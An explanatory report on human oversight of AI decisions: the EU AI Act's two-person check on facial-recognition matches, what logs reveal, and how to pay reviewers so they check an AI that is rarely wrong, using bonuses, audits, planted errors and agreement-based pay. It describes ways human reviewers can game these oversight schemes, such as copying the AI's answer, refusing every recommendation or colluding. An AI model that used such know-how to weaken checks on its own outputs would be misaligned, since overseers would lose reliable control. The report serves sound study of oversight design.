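The rule requires two people to confirm a match but does not make a refusal final. Read literally, it would let a deployer ask a third person after the second refuses a match, and act if the third confirms it. If each person independently catches 80% of false matches, a false match gets past two people 4% of the time, or 10.4% of the time if a third can replace whoever refused.

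With people who only glance, the figure rises from 36% to 65%, which is worse than the 60% for one person glancing alone. A deployer could therefore follow the rule on every match and still let more errors through than if it had accepted a single checker's answer. Guidelines could prevent this by requiring the third person to see the refusal and the reason for it, or by making any refusal final.

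### What the logs can and cannot show

The January 2022 draft listed the minimum that logs for these systems must record, and Article 12 of the final Act keeps the list. It covers the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

The list does not include how long each person looked, what they looked at, whether they had seen their colleague's verdict or whether the match was correct. A log that met only the minimum would therefore have the same gap as Citibank's record of approvals, which showed who approved the payment but not how carefully they checked it.

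The share of matches that the checkers refuse depends as much on how often the system is wrong as on how careful they are, so it can't measure their care on its own. The table shows two invented pairs of checkers who check 1,000 matches in sequence and leave identical records.

| | False matches | First person refuses | Second person refuses | False matches that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
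| Careful pair, better system | 200 | 160 | 32 | 8 |
| Careless pair, worse system | 400 | 160 | 32 | 208 |

Each person in the first pair catches 80% of the false matches that reach them. In the second pair, the first person catches 40% and the second only 13% of what is left. A police force or company would still report 192 refusals in either case. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that human checking works, and a low one may only mean that the system is accurate.

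Blind checks produce much better records, which can be used to estimate how many false matches both people missed. Suppose that two people independently refuse 160 matches each and that 128 of these are the same. Each person refused 128 of the 160 that the other refused, which suggests that each catches about 80% of false matches. If 160 is 80% of the total, there were about 200 false matches. Together the two people refused 192 of them, so about eight got through. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

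If two people only glance at the matches and each refuses 80, with 32 refused by both, that would give a catch rate of 40% for each person and 72 false matches that got through. The deployer can work this out without knowing whether any particular match is correct, as long as it sends every match to both people and logs both verdicts.

The method does not count false matches that no checker can detect. If 50 of the 200 false matches are pairs of faces that nobody can tell apart, two careful checkers might each refuse 120 of the other 150, with 96 refused by both. The calculation then gives 150 false matches, of which six got through, when in fact 56 of the 200 did. The result is also wrong if checkers refuse correct matches. A deployer would need to test the method on matches already known to be true or false.

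In live identification, staff who approach a person because of a match and ask for proof of identity usually find out at once whether the match was wrong. A railway company could then hold both checkers responsible for confirming it, whereas a benefits office may wait months for an appeal to reveal a mistake. The railway company learns much less when checkers refuse to confirm a match, because nobody approaches the person. But the logs keep the input behind each match, so a third person can re-examine a sample of refusals later.

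### Protection or false comfort

The strongest argument for the rule is that it gives a second person the power to say no. Human oversight can become a formality when people are held responsible for harm they have no means of preventing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control" in this way. Article 14(5) avoids the worst version of this problem because the two people must have authority and the deployer cannot act without their confirmation. Logging their names also makes it harder for an organisation to blame the machine.

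Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but the rule does not require anyone to measure that. A deployer risks a fine for acting without two confirmations, yet it does not break this particular rule if two trained people glance at a false match and confirm it. The easiest way to comply is therefore to collect two quick confirmations, and managers, courts and the person wrongly identified could take the resulting records as evidence of a serious review.

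*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a philosophical account by Sterz and colleagues, on which an overseer is effective only with the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14(5) requires the two people to have authority, which gives them the power, and competence and training, which give them the knowledge. Nothing in the paragraph corresponds to motivation, which a colleague's presence can weaken.

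Reviewers may find it hard to stay motivated even without a colleague. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of three people oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and focus on those answers, or to check borderline cases.

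Article 14(5) rules out that kind of selection, because two people must confirm every identification the deployer wants to act on. This is reasonable when a single mistake can get somebody detained or thrown out of a station, but it makes the work more like the task that the participants disliked. A deployer could still show checkers where the system tends to fail, so that they know which matches to study longest. A study of twelve people grading tests is weak evidence about security staff, who may also find checking faces more engaging than grading exam answers.

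The participants also wanted to exchange views with other overseers. A strict reading of "separately" would seem to forbid this, but there is no conflict if the two people talk only after both have entered their verdicts and the log keeps both verdicts. Discussing the matches they disagreed on would also give them feedback, which the Act does not provide for.

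## Paying people to check an AI that is rarely wrong

The AI Act leaves it to the deployer to motivate its two checkers to work carefully. The deployer could pay them a bonus for correct decisions, but the bonus motivates them less as the AI system improves, because more of the decisions would have been correct without their checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

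### What a bonus for correct decisions costs

A simple version shows why. Suppose an AI system gets a share *p* of its recommendations wrong. A caseworker who reads the file catches a wrong recommendation with probability 0.7, as in the earlier example of two readers, and one who doesn't read it confirms whatever the system recommends. Reading takes effort worth *c*, and the office pays a bonus *B* whenever the final decision is correct. The decision is correct with probability 1 − *p* if the caseworker doesn't read the file and 1 − 0.3*p* if they do. Reading therefore raises the chance of a bonus by 0.7*p*, and is worthwhile only if

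*B* ≥ *c*/(0.7*p*).

The bonus must be at least 29*c* if the AI is wrong 5% of the time and 143*c* if it is wrong 1% of the time.

Almost all of this money is wasted. At a 1% error rate, the office pays the bonus on 99.7% of files. If reading a file takes 2.20 euros' worth of effort, the office pays an average of 313 euros per file, or about 45,000 euros for each error caught. Reading is worth the effort whenever a wrongful stop does more than 314 euros of harm. So if the harm is between 314 and about 45,000 euros, the files should be read, but the office would lose money by paying for it this way.

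A penalty for wrong decisions gives the same incentive at much less cost to the office, because it applies to few files. But a fixed penalty also gives a weaker incentive as errors become rarer. In the first example of the two caseworkers, one recommendation in ten was wrong, and a caseworker working alone read carefully to avoid a penalty of 100 euros. If the AI's error rate falls below 5.5%, careful reading saves the caseworker less in expected penalties than the 2.20 euros it costs, so the caseworker starts to skim. At an error rate of 5%, 2.5% of all files then end in a wrongful stop, compared with 1% when the error rate was 10%. The error rate would have to fall to 2% to bring wrongful stops back down to 1%.

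This is one reason why, in Bastani and Cachon's analysis, a rational manager might prefer a less reliable AI. Managers might also delay adopting AI, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures. Dell'Acqua had earlier modelled the same tension between an AI's accuracy and the effort of the people working with it in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. There is some evidence that people behave this way. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

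Reviewers who check less are not always shirking, though. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who bears the full consequences of any error that gets through and so has no incentive to shirk. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with one that escapes, the worker should stop checking once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.85%. Above that rate, the worker checks just enough to let 0.85% of drafts through with an error, so a better AI saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that escape. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI is good enough to leave unchecked would take 352 audited drafts with no errors.

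A reviewer may also stop checking suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a tiny difference in how well two people can verify an AI's work may lead one to check it and the other to accept it unread. Two caseworkers with nearly identical records could therefore respond very differently to the same new system.

### Why cleverer bonuses don't solve it

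Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no bonus based only on whether the final outputs are correct avoids the problem, even a more complicated one such as a large prize for a month without mistakes. They assume that the employer can't fine anyone, and that pay never falls when an additional output is correct.

If pay rises by a fixed amount per correct output and people care only about average pay, the average payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Under other pay rules, it must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*, and faster if people value each extra euro less than the last. When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the 1/*p* bound rises fivefold and the logarithmic bound rises by about half. Both bounds grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

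The theorem does not rule out a bonus that depends on what the reviewer changed. If the office pays only when a caseworker refuses a recommendation that was wrong, the bonus must still be 143*c* at a 1% error rate. But the office pays it on only 0.7% of files, so the average payment is just *c* per file.

That is much cheaper, but it makes pay depend heavily on luck. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 files, the bonus has to be 1,429*c*, and a careful caseworker who reads 1,000 files a month has about an even chance of earning nothing that month. People who dislike risk would want extra pay to accept that risk. The office would also have to find out which refusals were justified.

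### Two reviewers who share one result

Adding a second reviewer raises the bonus each one needs. This extension is this report's own, not Bastani and Cachon's. If the office rewards two people for the same final decision and both read the file, each one's reading raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.21*p* instead of 0.7*p*, as with the earlier pair of readers. Each therefore needs a bonus of *c*/(0.21*p*), which is 95*c* if the AI is wrong 5% of the time and 476*c* if it is wrong 1% of the time.

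At a 1% error rate, the office would therefore pay the pair about 952*c* per file for effort worth 2*c*. Bonuses between 143*c* and 476*c* each would bring back the volunteer's dilemma. If the office then chose one of them to read the file, it would pay both people for one reading.

A reviewer needs a larger bonus when their colleague catches more errors. Compared with the bonus for a reviewer working alone, the required bonus is 3.3 times as large if the colleague catches 70% of errors and ten times as large if the colleague catches 90%.

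There seems to be no published model of an employer paying two or more people to check one AI system. Yin and colleagues, Lijo, and Huang and colleagues all model a single person. The closest experiment is the simulated control room in Berlin, where two people checked the same automatic system, but their pay did not depend on the faults they found.

### Random audits

The office could reread a random sample of each caseworker's files and charge them for any error they missed. Each person would then answer for their own verdicts, so the rule can be used with a pair as well as with one person. But Yin and colleagues include spot checks among the rules that fail, because a randomly chosen file is almost always correct whether or not anyone read it.

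Suppose the auditors reread one file in ten and never miss an error. At a 1% error rate, the charge for each missed error the auditors find must be at least 1,429*c*, or about 3,100 euros for a caseworker whose effort is worth 2.20 euros per file. Few employers could impose a charge that large. The rereading costs only about 0.1*c* per file for each caseworker.

Auditors have the same problem as the people they audit. If a careful caseworker has already caught 70% of the errors, only about three files in 1,000 still contain one. An auditor paid for correct final decisions would need a bonus of 476*c* to read a file properly, just as a second reader would.

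An audit can avoid this difficulty by checking the reviewer's effort instead of the decision, as the inspections in Nalbantian and Schotter's experiment did. The benefits office could ask a caseworker a question that only someone who had read the file could answer, such as what the claimant earned in March. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 50*c*, asking about one file in 50 would be enough to make reading worthwhile, however rarely the AI was wrong.

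Caseworkers could game such questions by looking up only the facts they expected the office to ask about. They could also read everything without thinking about it, as the people who followed the robot in Berlin may have done. With two reviewers, the office would have to question them separately, before they could share answers.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI assistant give a wrong answer on a randomly chosen share ρ of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks. The worker doesn't know in advance which tasks these are and earns a bonus for correcting the errors. The incentive to check therefore depends on ρ, which the employer chooses, and no longer on the AI's own error rate.

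In the example, a caseworker will read every file if the bonus for catching a planted error is at least *c*/(0.7ρ), even if the AI never makes a mistake. If 5% of files contain a planted error, the minimum bonus is about 29*c*. The office pays it on 3.5% of files, which averages *c* per file. The table compares this with the other bonuses for one caseworker, with average payments given per file.

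| What earns the bonus | Bonus, AI wrong 5% of the time | Average payment | Bonus, AI wrong 1% of the time | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decision, one reviewer | 29*c* | 28*c* | 143*c* | 142*c* |
| Correct final decision, two reviewers | 95*c* | 95*c* | 476*c* | 476*c* |
| Each AI error the person catches | 29*c* | *c* | 143*c* | *c* |
| Each planted error the person catches (5% of files) | 29*c* | *c* | 29*c* | *c* |
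| Each planted error that either of two reviewers catches (5% of files) | 95*c* | 4.3*c* | 95*c* | 4.3*c* |

Planted errors therefore work with several reviewers, and they work best when each person earns the bonus for their own catches. A shared bonus still gets both reviewers to read, but it costs more than four times as much.

The office also has to pay for the time spent preparing and reading the planted files. Yin and colleagues calculate the best share of items to plant for getting the most precise statistics from data that people label. If the fixed cost of each item is half the burden of full effort, the employer should plant errors in about 9% of items when the bonus is ten times that burden, and in about 5% when it is 20 times. A benefits office would face a different trade-off, because it also has to make sure that planted errors its caseworkers miss don't take away anyone's money.

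Reviewers will try to recognise the planted errors. If they can, they will read those files and skim the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answers or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce in large numbers but may look artificial. Real mistakes look natural, but an employer may not have enough of them. Caseworkers who sit together could also warn each other about files they recognise.

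A simpler way to cheat is to refuse every recommendation. This wouldn't earn the bonus in Yin and colleagues' labelling tasks, because the worker has to supply the right answer. But a caseworker who only confirms or refuses could collect the bonus on every planted error without reading a file, earning 1.4*c* per file, whereas careful reading only just covers its cost. To deter this, the office would need to charge about 1.5*c* for each correct recommendation refused, assuming it found out about all of them. It could include files whose recommendations it knows to be correct to help detect these refusals.

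Planted errors also help an employer find out who is careful. In the earlier banking example, 10,000 payments were too few to tell a careful approver from a hasty one. With 100 planted errors among them, the careful approver would catch about 90 and the hasty one about 50.

There is little evidence that paying people to find planted errors works. Yin and colleagues tested their method on a survey about the 2020 American election and on protein data. Compared with three other methods, it reduced the budget needed for equally precise results by roughly 80% on the survey and roughly 70% on the protein data. But they used a formula to set how much effort the workers made, so these savings assume that people respond to pay exactly as the model predicts.

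The planted faults in the Berlin control room provide better evidence on human behaviour, although the people there expected individual feedback rather than money. Airports already plant fake weapons and could use them to test bonuses on working screeners.

### Paying reviewers to agree

When nobody can establish the right answer, even for a sample of files, an office could pay two reviewers when their verdicts agree. On its own, this is a bad idea, because two caseworkers who confirm everything agree on every file without reading any. Even if one of them does read the files, the other's reading raises the chance of agreement by only 0.28*p*, so the bonus has to be 357*c* at a 1% error rate.

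In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a payment rule for people who label data online. Reviewers earn money when they agree on the same item but lose money when their answers on different items match. Two people who always confirm match just as often on different items as on the same one, so they earn nothing.

Two careful readers earn something because they tend to refuse the same files. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, they agree on 99.58% of shared files, while their verdicts on different files match 98.61% of the time. Paying each reviewer 103*c* for every agreement on a shared file, and deducting 103*c* for every match on different files, is enough to cover the effort of reading. This costs the office an average of only *c* per file for each reviewer, and nobody has to find out which verdicts were correct.

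Unfortunately, caseworkers can also agree by copying an AI. Suppose they enter their own decisions, "stop" or "continue", and the AI recommends each half the time. Two people who copy the AI agree on every shared file and on half of the files they don't share, a gap of 50 percentage points. Two people who read carefully have a gap of only 49.6 points, because sometimes only one of them spots the AI's mistake. Copying therefore pays more than reading and takes no effort.

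The office could prevent this by paying only for agreement about whether to confirm or refuse the AI's recommendation. But if the screen shows how confident the AI is, both caseworkers can refuse the recommendations with the lowest confidence. They could also conspire to refuse every tenth file, which would make the gap 18 points, compared with about one point for honest work. Comparing each person with a randomly chosen colleague from a large group would make conspiring harder, so this is one remedy that works better with more reviewers.

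### A bonus for disagreeing with the machine

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested another kind of bonus on 180 people recruited online. It assumes that people follow an AI when deciding for themselves isn't worth the effort. In its model, someone who earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one and values the effort of deciding at 1 penny will follow the AI even if their own chance of being right is up to 17 percentage points higher than the AI's.

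Each participant had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the task themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the task themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the task themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

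| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Changing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people normally outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer outright. But many people in the fixed-bonus group seem to have clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus, and some said so in their comments. The 45% counted as copying includes people who honestly reached the same answer as the AI, so the true figure is lower.

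The changing bonus did better because it directed effort to the photographs where people were most useful. But the overall gain in accuracy was only one percentage point, and its statistical significance is doubtful. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations between two groups of 60 people would normally give a test statistic of about 0.5, but Holstein and colleagues report 5.04. Their weighting of the data may have made the sample seem much larger than it was. The drop in reliance on the AI is too large for this problem to cast doubt on it.

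The changing bonus fits Bastani and Cachon's advice, as Knowledge at Wharton reports it, that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak ones. However, the bonus gives reviewers no extra reason to look for mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence. In the experiment, people accepted the AI's answer on 45% of photographs without a bonus and on 10% of those with one. A benefits office that paid extra only for doubtful cases would still need planted errors, or something similar, among those where the AI is confident.

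Each participant worked alone with the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of bonus would work in a pair. The bonus rewards each person's own answers, so adding a colleague wouldn't weaken it. But if two people both clicked "solve" and copied the AI, the record would look like two independent judgments that agreed.

### Journal reviewers who let an AI write the report

Academic journals ask several researchers to review each paper, mostly without pay, and a reviewer can now have an AI write the report. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models reviewers who can decline an invitation, read the paper and write the report themselves, or accept and submit an AI's report. They value being seen to have written a convincing report. Submitting an AI's report earns them a share γ of that reward, and γ grows as AI improves.

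In the model's main example, the reward for a convincing report is 0.25 and accepting an invitation carries a burden of 0.08, before any effort of reading. Submitting an AI's report is therefore worthwhile once γ passes 0.08/0.25, or 0.32. Below that point, only the most conscientious one in eight people accept, and all of them read the paper. Above it, everybody accepts. At the threshold, the same one in eight still read the paper, but the other seven in eight submit reports that contain no information.

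The journal gets more reports, but each is less informative. If it invites two reviewers just after the threshold, there is only a 23% chance that at least one of them will read the paper, and it would need to invite 18 to raise that chance above 90%. As AI improves further, reading eventually adds too little to the reward of even conscientious reviewers.

Hakobyan finds that the best number of reviewers stays the same until AI reaches the threshold. It may then rise, if an extra report contains enough information to justify the cost of inviting another reviewer. As AI reports become almost as convincing as real ones, the best number falls to one. This result does not depend on free-riding, because each reviewer's reward in the model is the same however many others the journal invites. If conscientious reviewers also relied on one another, large panels would look even worse.

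The editor in the model can also pay for software that detects AI reports, but the software only removes some of them after submission. It doesn't deter reviewers from submitting them, because the model assumes that reviewers ignore the risk of detection. Since the remaining reports are more informative, authors work harder on polishing their papers to impress the reviewers, which doesn't improve the research. Hakobyan therefore recommends combining detection with a higher acceptance rate, so that authors don't lose out. Even the best combination leaves the editor worse off than before.

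*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes instead that people check the AI's report openly. Two people write full reviews, which an AI checks, and two others independently supervise a critique written by an AI. If supervising the critique takes a quarter as long as a full review, the human work falls from the paper's baseline of four ordinary reviews to the equivalent of two and a half. This saving assumes that neither supervisor leaves the checking to the other, which is a risk because their checks are substitutes.
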